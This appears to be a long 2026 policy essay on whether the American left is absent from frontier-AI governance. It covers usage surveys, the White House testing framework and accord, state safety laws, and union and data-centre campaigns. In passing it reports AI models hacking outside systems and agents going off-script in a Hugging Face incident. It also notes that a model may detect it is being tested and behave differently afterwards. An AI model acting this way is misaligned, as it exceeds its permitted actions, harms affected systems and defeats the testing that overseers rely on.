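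Industry now builds the leading systems. The left-wing blogger jodi7768 reports in *Missing from the Future*, citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, that companies produced 91 per cent of the best-performing models by 2020. But that figure doesn't measure the opinions of the people who built the models. Optimists may have moved to industry, or researchers may have become optimistic after joining companies whose success would make them rich. Either would leave university researchers more sceptical than those in companies.

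People who distrust the AI companies can still learn about frontier AI from former insiders. Futrelle reports that two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, left in September to join METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

Slow academic publishing is another proposed cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said that by the time academics get through peer review, whatever they were trying to say is irrelevant. In AI, delay favours pessimists about what the systems can do, because the systems keep improving and an old test will usually underrate the current model. The effect is probably strongest on readers outside computer science, because computer scientists commonly post papers online before review.

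Many people also remember the technology industry's earlier promises. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy analyst who doesn't share the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the industry had lost credibility by spending the previous decade on blockchain and cryptocurrencies. In *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, Diehl adds the metaverse, the gig economy and the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos to the list.

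Past disappointments justify a low starting estimate, but that estimate should change with new evidence. Suppose someone gives a heavily promoted technology a one in ten chance of being important. They then see a result that is 20 times more likely if the technology is important than if it isn't. The odds that it is important rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69 per cent. Someone who never updates their estimate is no longer being cautious. Diehl, who is sympathetic to the backlash, concedes that programmers plainly find coding assistants useful, and writes that denying this weakens the rest of the critique.

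Social penalties may keep some people quiet. In May 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he would post less on Bluesky, a social network popular with the left, because discussing AI there was so fraught. A left-wing journalist replied that perhaps they could chase him "off the goddamn earth too". Ó hÉigeartaigh said people regularly called him a useful idiot for the technology companies. Diehl blames platforms that reward the most extreme opinions, and says he has stopped using them for that reason.

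These stories are about people who argue in public, and may not apply to anyone else. When Pew Research Center asked Americans who don't use chatbots why, fewer than one in five cited fear of being judged. Six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason.

Academics may also resent AI because it works. A historian who commented anonymously on Kagan-Kans's essay wrote that humanities scholars cared less about whether chatbots could do what companies promised than about the damage to education, since students could now skip the work of learning to write. The historian described the claim that ChatGPT gets everything wrong as a way of coping with this problem. One comment proves little, but it illustrates how people can say "it's only autocomplete" without having reached that view by studying the technology.

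### How much the quotations can prove

Kagan-Kans supports his claim that left-wing magazines converged on the autocomplete view mainly with one quotation each from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1. He did not count how many of their articles took a different view. A better test would be to collect every article on AI from a fixed list of left-wing and right-wing magazines, remove the titles and authors' names, and ask readers to record what each article claimed about the technology's abilities.

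Not all the quotations show people dismissing AI's capabilities, either. The N+1 quotation denies that language models have judgement or intelligence, but credits them with "unrivaled pattern-processing power". A clearer example of dismissal comes from Will Menaker, a host of the podcast *Chapo Trap House*, who responded to a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel first.

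Kagan-Kans acknowledges exceptions. He praises The New Yorker, New York magazine and The New York Times for considering a wide range of views, and writes that left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals do. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress, told Kagan-Kans that constituents who approached him were worried about what AI could do.

This concession weakens the exclusion claim considerably. Legislators and their staff can vote on rules and question companies, while magazine writers can only influence the people who do. Jacobin reported that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the country had a strict safety system. They would not plan such a bill if they considered AI a fancy autocomplete.

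The better evidence for Kagan-Kans's view comes from people inside the movement. Bracy, who runs the campaign group TechEquity, writes that anyone working on AI policy on the left has to admit that the dismissive view is widespread. She mostly agrees with him, because she thinks voters won't listen to a party that treats AI as unimportant. Yet her group leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations in California, and its policies assume that AI will have profound effects. So the dismissive view may be common in conversation without determining what the organisations do.

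The blogger jodi7768 also worries that the left is absorbed in local fights against data centres and has little to say beyond the environment and the cost of living, while "feuding tech lords" set the direction of the future. She thinks the left is absent because it is busy with these issues, and she does not accuse it of thinking AI is fake.

Others on the left reject the charge. Aftermath argues that leftists who love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines can hardly hate technology, and that they object to companies using it to exploit workers. This objection would hold even if Jackson were wrong about word prediction. Merchant goes further in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, citing polls and successful campaigns. Goedecke makes a left-wing case for using AI, arguing that it can help people without a professional education write letters that companies and regulators take seriously.

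Coverage in some of the magazines has also changed. The Nation, one of the four that Kagan-Kans quoted, published Futrelle's attack on "AI risk deniers" in September 2026. Three days later the socialist magazine Jacobin ran an article by Leigh Phillips that accepted many complaints about hype but pointed out that the wolf in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" was real. The older view survives elsewhere. In late October International Viewpoint, another socialist magazine, began a series by Smith with *In the crosshairs of AI*, which still discussed both the financial and the existential claims about AI as "hype". The view of AI as autocomplete was therefore less fixed than Kagan-Kans's essay implied, although some of its audience shifted only after an alarming series of incidents.

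### Which party's supporters use AI

Bruenig worried that the left would abstain from using AI in politics while the right used it. In support, Kagan-Kans cited figures from the American Association of Political Consultants showing that 44 per cent of Republican consultants used AI daily for work, compared with 28 per cent of Democratic consultants.

The figure comes from AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025), a survey of 200 current and former members in April and May 2025. Only about 88 were Democrats and 80 were Republicans. Even if these were random samples, the 16-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The survey found that consultants were reluctant to use AI largely because they didn't know how or felt uncomfortable with it, which is different from thinking it can't do anything.

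A follow-up in March 2026 found a similar gap, with 64 per cent of Republican consultants and 49 per cent of Democratic consultants using AI daily (AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026)). The second result makes the gap more believable. But the gap can quickly lose its importance, since Democratic consultants used AI more in 2026 than Republican consultants had the year before.

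Larger surveys of other groups give a different picture.

| Group | Measure | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Ever use a chatbot | 50 | 49 |
| Workers, early 2026 (Bloom and Makridis) | Use AI at work at least a few times a week | 30 | 25 |
| Federal policymakers and senior staff, published April 2026 (Axios) | Use AI daily | 57 | 69 |
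| Political consultants, spring 2025 (AAPC) | Use AI daily for work | 28 | 44 |
| Political consultants, March 2026 (AAPC) | Use AI daily for work | 49 | 64 |

Democrats in the general public show no sign of avoiding AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 53 per cent of them said they had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 45 per cent of Republicans.

The most careful study of workers, *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), uses 34,749 Gallup survey responses from 2024 and 2025 from workers aged 25 to 65. Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI at least a few times a week. But 57 per cent of the Democrats had a degree, compared with 30 per cent of the Republicans, and graduates use AI more. Between Democrats and Republicans with similar education, the gap was only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Among those who also had similar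 backgrounds and worked in the same broad occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI often.

We would expect that last result if dislike of AI kept a few Democrats from using it, but it could also reflect differences between jobs that broad categories miss. The two-point gap is small either way. The unadjusted figures measure how many people in each party have regular experience with AI, and Democrats are ahead on that measure.

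Political professionals, whose absence from the technical debate would matter most, are the exception. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. Republicans were 12 percentage points more likely to use AI every day, and 13 per cent of Democrats did not use it in their daily work, compared with 5 per cent of Republicans. Part of the gap may come from their jobs, as it did among workers generally, because Republicans controlled the administration and the two parties' staff were doing different work.

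Institutional rules also play a part. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). An official said Gemini worked well with the committee's existing tools and staff were using AI more than before.

People who make little use of AI don't necessarily doubt what it can do. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* describes a survey of 68 campaign professionals. Among them, 61 per cent of Republicans and 25 per cent of Democrats used AI to make images, video or audio. Yet 86 per cent of the Democrats thought that AI would be essential to staying competitive within two election cycles, compared with 65 per cent of the Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to have a formal policy on its use (32 per cent,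 compared with 10 per cent). The exact figures mean little with only around 30 people from each party, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if Democrats used AI less because they dismissed its capabilities.

None of these surveys measures participation in technical debate. A consultant who writes fundraising emails with a chatbot every day may know nothing about testing frontier models. But regular use probably makes it harder to believe that AI can't do anything. If so, Democratic staff in Washington are at somewhat greater risk of misjudging the technology than Democratic voters.

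### The same steps on the right

The right closes off the discussion in a different way, when someone accepts that AI is powerful but refuses to hear that it is dangerous. Most writers on the right do accept that it is powerful, and Kagan-Kans praises conservative magazines such as Commentary and The New Atlantis for taking the technology seriously.

*The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026) describes a developing consensus on the right that "AI doomerism" is "dumb if not dastardly". Day, a senior editor at The American Conservative, disagrees. He thinks the Hugging Face incident established as fact that agents can go off-script, which had previously been speculation. He reports that his magazine's executive director and several of its regular contributors disagree with him.

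The right-wing argument can follow much the same steps as the left-wing one. The word "doomer", like "autocomplete" on the left, seems to settle the question before anyone looks at the evidence. Both sides then turn to motives. Left-wing critics say that warnings about AI help companies sell it, while Trump and the tech right say that resisting or regulating it helps China or established firms. Preparation then looks harmful, not just pointless. In a 2023 manifesto, Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress and described preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down as a form of murder.

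Distrust of the messenger can keep conservatives out of the technical debate, as cryptocurrency does for people on the left. Day says that it pains him to agree with Ezra Klein, a liberal New York Times columnist who wants AI regulated, and spends several sentences on Klein's past opinions about sex and race before discussing the technology. A conservative who stopped reading at Klein's name would miss the argument about unreliable agents. Day faced some social disapproval for his view, or expected to, but his magazine published it.

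People on the left who dismiss AI's capabilities and people on the right who scorn "doomers" can end up with the same gap in knowledge. Suppose a company reports that its new model behaved safely in every test. Safety researchers would ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, and whether it would behave differently after testing. Somebody who thinks the model is a toy has no reason to ask, and neither does somebody who thinks it is powerful but that only hysterics worry about it.

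Republicans who dismiss safety research can do so while holding office. They may make worse decisions as a result, but they still take part in AI governance. The populist right does have less influence over the administration, but its members mostly believe that AI is powerful, so dismissing AI's capabilities can't be the reason.

The evidence about the right has the same flaw as the evidence about the left. Day is one commentator describing other commentators, and he doesn't count them. Not everyone on the right has contempt for people who worry about AI. Many Republican voters think AI is developing too quickly, and the administration's Super Intelligence Force has commissioned work on controlling AI models.

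## Who is let into the decisions on advanced AI

In early August 2026, White House officials showed a group of AI companies the government's finished plan for testing frontier models before release. The companies' staff could read the plan but could not scan or photograph it. The officials did not show it to campaign groups, academics or state legislators. Some of those left out dislike AI and others are enthusiastic about it, so hostility to AI can't fully explain why they were excluded.

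The third link of the exclusion claim covers both withdrawal and exclusion. The balance between the two differs across the White House, the companies and the state legislatures, which are the main places where people make rules for frontier AI.

### The June 2026 order

Trump signed the order behind the plan on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The argument over the order was largely inside the administration. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of debate over how to weigh worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks against the case for lighter oversight.

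A company that takes part first asks the government whether its new model is a "covered frontier model". Officials decide by testing the model's hacking abilities on classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). If the model is covered, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the company releases it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together, and later to the public. The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

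Companies helped write the details of the Trump AI framework. Officials sent them a draft and they sent back edits, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

The final version of Trump's AI framework covers only closed models, whose makers do not release the underlying files. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. According to the article, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and one source paraphrased the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

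Leaving out open models, which anyone can download, matters for long-term risk because a developer can't recall a dangerous model once others have copies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an advocate of open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, and Nvidia's staff attended the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Huang may have had nothing to do with the decision, but outsiders can't check because they can't see who asked for which changes.

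The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only days earlier. Safety researchers and campaigners would probably have pointed out this omission if anyone had shown them the draft.

### Attempts to see the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of executive power, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued that the administration was deciding, without any oversight from Congress or outside experts, which companies could release their products. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from California, gave a declaration supporting the lawsuit.

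The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official list of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework takes up seven pages, and a draft executive order, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority, takes up another seven. The other 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify the trusted partners that may use a model early. Officials said they withheld the emails because the names came from confidential customer lists. Companies' existing customers therefore have a route to early access that independent researchers may lack.

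The government's main reason for secrecy is national security. This is a good reason to hide the benchmarks, because a published hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it, but a weaker reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the companies' obligations. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, published by the AI Now Institute, quotes Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the institute, who said the public could not judge the benchmarks or see which organisations were shaping the framework.

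AI Now has long criticised the industry, but many of the others who complained had not. Twenty-eight organisations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), including the progressive Center for American Progress and the consumer group Public Citizen, but also Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, and the free-market R Street Institute. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, R Street's Adam Thierer said the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Some AI developers were unhappy too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics feared officials were quietly deciding which firms would get a head start.

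In an earlier consultation, in February 2025, the same administration invited the public to comment on its planned AI strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, sent a response (Van Beek, 2025, *Recommendations for AI Action Plan*). So did the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which asked for stronger reporting requirements on frontier developers. These groups stopped commenting over the following year because the government stopped asking, not because they had become more hostile to AI. Their 2025 comments did not give them much influence, but they do show that the groups were willing to take part.

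Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Critics are therefore absent from the testing framework because they were refused access, which they had sought by letter, by formal request and in court. Conservatives and free-market groups who like the technology were also refused, so hostility to AI can't explain the exclusion. State legislators' views on whom to consult had suggested that Republicans would give companies more weight as advisers than Democrats would, and the framework is consistent with that.

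### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft had attended the August meeting on the framework, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), but did not sign the accord.

The accord is one page long and, unlike the framework, public. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behaved as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking others. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns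 day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", and noted that the text left room for future laws.

The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that each company had now promised to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold an independent board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

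The order of these deadlines is odd, since a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Companies also pay for their own financial audits, but in finance the law sets accounting rules and regulators can punish negligent auditors. The AI auditors will depend on companies for their fees, access and probably much of their definition of safety. They could still find serious problems, and a company that ignored a critical report could be harmed if the report leaked.

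The companies agreed the dates with the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of his three deputies is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Other members include the vice-president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks. The membership list in *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) includes nobody from the opposition party, a trade union or a campaign group.

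The force has 120 days from mid-October to decide how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is designing the system through which companies will report incidents, and that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The force has also asked the president's science advisers to write its report on AI risk, which lets scientists contribute, but only those the president has chosen.

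Public opinion had no obvious representative at the accord's signing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The only person there known for advocating a slower pace was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called the accord "a start".

### The dispute with Anthropic

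Amodei's presence at the White House was surprising, because the administration had spent much of the year punishing his company. The dispute began over military contracts. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which a foreign enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

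The department had other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, argued that the government now had a licensing system in practice. OpenAI had also limited a model's release at the government's request, but Anthropic had fared worse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, linked its criticism of the secret framework to its earlier complaint that the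 administration had singled out Anthropic's models.

Anthropic is not hostile to AI. It builds some of the world's most capable models and sells them for thousands of purposes. Its opposition to two uses does not make it hostile to AI, any more than wanting a human to approve each strike makes a general hostile to AI. The company also doesn't dismiss AI's capabilities or abstain from technical work. It passes every test that Kagan-Kans sets for the left, and the administration still tried to drive it out of government business.

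However, Anthropic kept its place in the discussions about rules. It attended the August meeting on the framework and signed the September accord, even though Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". The government needed Anthropic there because a testing scheme that left out a leading developer would miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Access in Washington seems to depend more on owning a frontier model than on expertise or a friendly attitude. Officials can ignore campaign groups with few consequences because these groups have no models to withhold.

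The case partly supports a weaker version of the exclusion claim. Anthropic was the company most associated with calls for caution, and it received the harshest treatment. Trump's officials may have disliked its politics as much as its contract terms. If so, criticising the pace of AI did hurt Anthropic, but because the people in power penalised it, not because it withdrew.

### Staff inside the companies

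Much of the practical governance of frontier AI happens inside the companies that build it. Their staff see new models first, design the safety tests, judge which results are serious enough to take to executives, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also understand the technology best. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, outsiders have a poor understanding of what is driving AI's progress because much of the best information stays inside the companies.

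Staff who think their company is behaving recklessly can leave, or stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, since managers have a reason to listen to people they don't want to lose. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best-informed critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries, partly because its most demanding customers had switched to lorries and stopped complaining.

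OpenAI's experience shows how powerful a mass threat to quit can be. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days. Those employees were defending their chief executive, but safety staff could in principle make the same threat to defend a safety measure. They would need far more colleagues to join them than have resigned so far.

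Raising concerns from inside a company can also fail. As Basu noted, The New York Times revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The people who gave those warnings had access and expertise that outside critics lack, but the executives still did not listen to them.

Nine days after that report, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who follow his advice stop lending their skills and reputation to companies they distrust, and they can usually speak more freely. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he risked losing his shares in the company. After the publicity, OpenAI released other former employees from such agreements. People who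 leave could join Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, which is recruiting researchers to work on an AI design that he thinks would be safer. Critics doubt that it can match the leading companies' spending.

The drawbacks of leaving are less visible. A company can replace a safety researcher with someone equally skilled who objects less often, and executives might welcome the change. Leavers' knowledge also goes out of date, perhaps within months. And a researcher who leaves a frontier company still has to live with whatever it builds, unlike someone who switches from rail to lorries and can forget about the railway. Hirschman thought that people in this position had reason to keep pressing for change even after they left.

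People who leave an AI company sometimes start a competitor. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted a stronger emphasis on safety. They gained control over one company's safety practices and probably set an example for others, but they also gave OpenAI another company to race against.

Bengio's advice makes most sense for people whose warnings have already failed, or who can move to an organisation that still tests frontier models, as the researchers who joined METR did. It makes less sense for someone who can still delay a dangerous release. A mass departure could have more effect than the same people leaving one at a time, because a company can't quickly replace a whole team.

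AI companies do employ safety-minded staff, but those who take Bengio's advice will choose to leave because they think AI is powerful and dangerous. The people Kagan-Kans describes withdraw because they think AI is overrated. His argument applies better to critics who would never consider working for an AI company. They have good moral reasons for refusing, but they give up any say over what happens before a model's release.

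Legal protection for whistleblowers lets employees raise concerns without relying on executives. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster technological progress, recommends that Congress pass laws on whistleblower protection and incident reporting for AI companies. California has already legislated on both.

### Frontier safety laws in California and New York

Democrats wrote the first two state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. California's came after Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had proposed SB 1047, and the CAIS Action Fund and two other groups had sponsored it. The bill won wide support in the legislature, but nearly the whole American technology industry opposed it. Bengio thought the bill's main strengths were transparency and liability,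 according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener used their recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which kept transparency requirements but dropped the old bill's liability provisions. Two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored it along with Economic Security Action California, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several business and technology associations opposed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

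SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who disclose serious dangers. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds may prove wrong, but anyone can read them and argue for different ones, which nobody outside the invited companies can do with the federal definition.

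In New York two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the RAISE Act. Bores has a degree in computer science and used to work for the data company Palantir. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, supported the bill. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

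In both states, critics of the industry chose the subject of the bills, wrote the first drafts and kept many of their provisions in the final laws. Companies and their allies also had influence, mostly in weakening the bills. The critics' role is strong evidence against the claim that the left as a whole has lost its say over frontier AI.

The laws that Wiener and Bores wrote are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that people who dismiss AI's capabilities get left out of these decisions. Both legislators take those capabilities seriously, as do the safety groups that worked with them. A legislator who thought language models were only autocomplete would have had no reason to write either law. Still, such doubts on the left did not stop these two Democrats from writing the laws, or keep a group focused on economic power from joining the campaign.

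Access also depended on holding office. Democrats control the legislatures and governorships in both states, so nobody could exclude them from the decisions there. At the federal level, where Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2026, Democrats with similar views had no comparable power over the testing framework. The contrast between Sacramento and the White House suggests that access depended more on who was in government than on what each side thought of AI.

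The states' influence could also be temporary. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework and suspend certain state AI laws for a time. If the final version covered frontier safety, Democrats in California and New York would lose control of the rules they had written.

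## What opponents of AI have won from outside

About a week after Kagan-Kans accused the left of missing out on AI, Brian Merchant replied in his newsletter, Blood in the Machine, with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. His piece is the main answer to the exclusion claim. If people who dislike AI can win over the public, stop construction and obtain laws and contracts, they may lose little by staying outside the industry.

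### Merchant's case

Merchant points to polls, which routinely find Americans more concerned than enthusiastic about AI. He adds that coalitions across the country have organised against data centres, often successfully, and that laws to rein in AI have found majority support in states such as New York, Colorado and California. He also notes that the public widely cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop executives from using AI to undermine their jobs.

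Merchant credits much of this to ideas from the left. Unions warned about managers using AI, environmental groups publicised data centres' energy use, and artists such as Molly Crabapple objected to companies training models on people's work without consent. He concedes that AI executives also contributed by announcing that they meant to automate the world's jobs.

The argument is weakest on public opinion. Republicans were the more worried party until 2025, and their worry probably didn't come from left-wing artists and environmental groups. Popular support also doesn't guarantee a law. Merchant mentions California's No Robo Bosses Act, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Newsom had vetoed it in October 2025.

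Merchant suspects that people who call the left ignorant about AI want to change the terms of the debate. Whatever their motives, he and Kagan-Kans are writing about different debates. Merchant means the contest for "American hearts and minds", while Kagan-Kans means the discussion of what increasingly powerful AI will do to humanity. The left could be winning over the public while missing from that discussion, which may be why Bracy called Merchant's reply persuasive but still sided mostly with the critics.

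By September 2026 Merchant was less happy with what the public was hearing about AI. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), he wrote that AI would not exterminate the human race, but that the idea that it could might help the movement against big technology companies. Twelve days later, in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), he complained that the extinction story left Anthropic and OpenAI poised to maximise their profits. If he is right, some of the new alarm about AI came from an argument he rejects, so he can't assume that everyone who felt it accepts his own.

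### The Hollywood strikes

The strikes are Merchant's best example because the unions disliked what the studios wanted to do with AI but still negotiated detailed rules for it.

The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, went on strike in May 2023. It had asked the studios to agree that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, that AI output could not count as "source material", and that nobody could train AI on its members' scripts. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. After 148 days on strike, the writers won a contract containing the first two rules. Studios must also disclose when material they give to writers comes from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but studios cannot require them to.

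The rule on source material protects writers' pay. Screenwriters generally earn less, and have weaker rights, when they adapt someone else's story than when they write their own. Without the rule, a studio could have asked a chatbot for a rough story and then hired a writer to "adapt" it at the lower rate. The union could block this only because its negotiators understood how studios might use AI and how Hollywood assigns credit.

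The writers won less on AI training. The contract left the question open, and the union only reserved the right to argue that the practice was illegal.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. A studio needs the performer's consent to make or use one, and generally must first describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms. It must also notify the union and offer to bargain before replacing human actors with wholly synthetic ones. Some actors thought these protections too weak, and 22 per cent of those voting opposed the contract.

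These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that hostility to AI shuts people out of its governance. The unions kept their place in negotiations despite their hostility. They also didn't need to think highly of the technology to bargain over it, because a studio that used even a bad chatbot script as a first draft could pay the writer less.

However, the unions had advantages that most critics of AI lack. American law obliges employers to bargain with a recognised union over pay and working conditions, and the strikers could shut down film and television production until the studios agreed. A campaign group has no legal power to make OpenAI bargain and no labour to withdraw. The closest equivalent would be a strike by the AI companies' own researchers.

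### Data centres on the ballot

Campaigners against data centres have usually wanted to block them rather than negotiate the details. They won two early victories in 2026. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, which was already home to a data-centre project that Trump supported, approved restrictions on future data centres by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres throughout the city by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and the ban will last until voters reverse it (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

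On 3 November 2026, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found 21 of them in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Granville, Urbana and several other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while Defiance, Sunbury and two others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing over $450 million. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. (Reason, a libertarian magazine, counted two industry victories.)

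The 40-out-of-41 result comes from an unrepresentative sample of American towns, because campaigners are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where many residents already oppose a project or have watched one go up nearby. But the result agrees with surveys of people who had no such measure to vote on. A Gallup survey in May found seven in ten Americans opposed to an AI data centre in their own community, and the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found big majorities against one nationally and in every Senate battleground.

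Local resistance had begun to affect construction well before November. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 75 projects, together worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. That is about as many projects as in all of 2025. The count combines cancellations with delays, which cost developers much less.

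A developer can also respond to a ban by building in the next town. Statewide action would be harder to avoid. In the spring, at least 11 states were considering pauses on new construction, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats then won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centres. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the country's planned growth in data-centre capacity.

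### Opposition in Republican areas

Democrats alone could not have produced these margins in many places. Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote, according to a founder of Conserve Ohio, the bipartisan group that campaigned for ten of them. In a town where 60 per cent of voters are Republicans and the rest are Democrats, a ban needs the support of at least half the Republicans to get 70 per cent, even if every Democrat votes for it.

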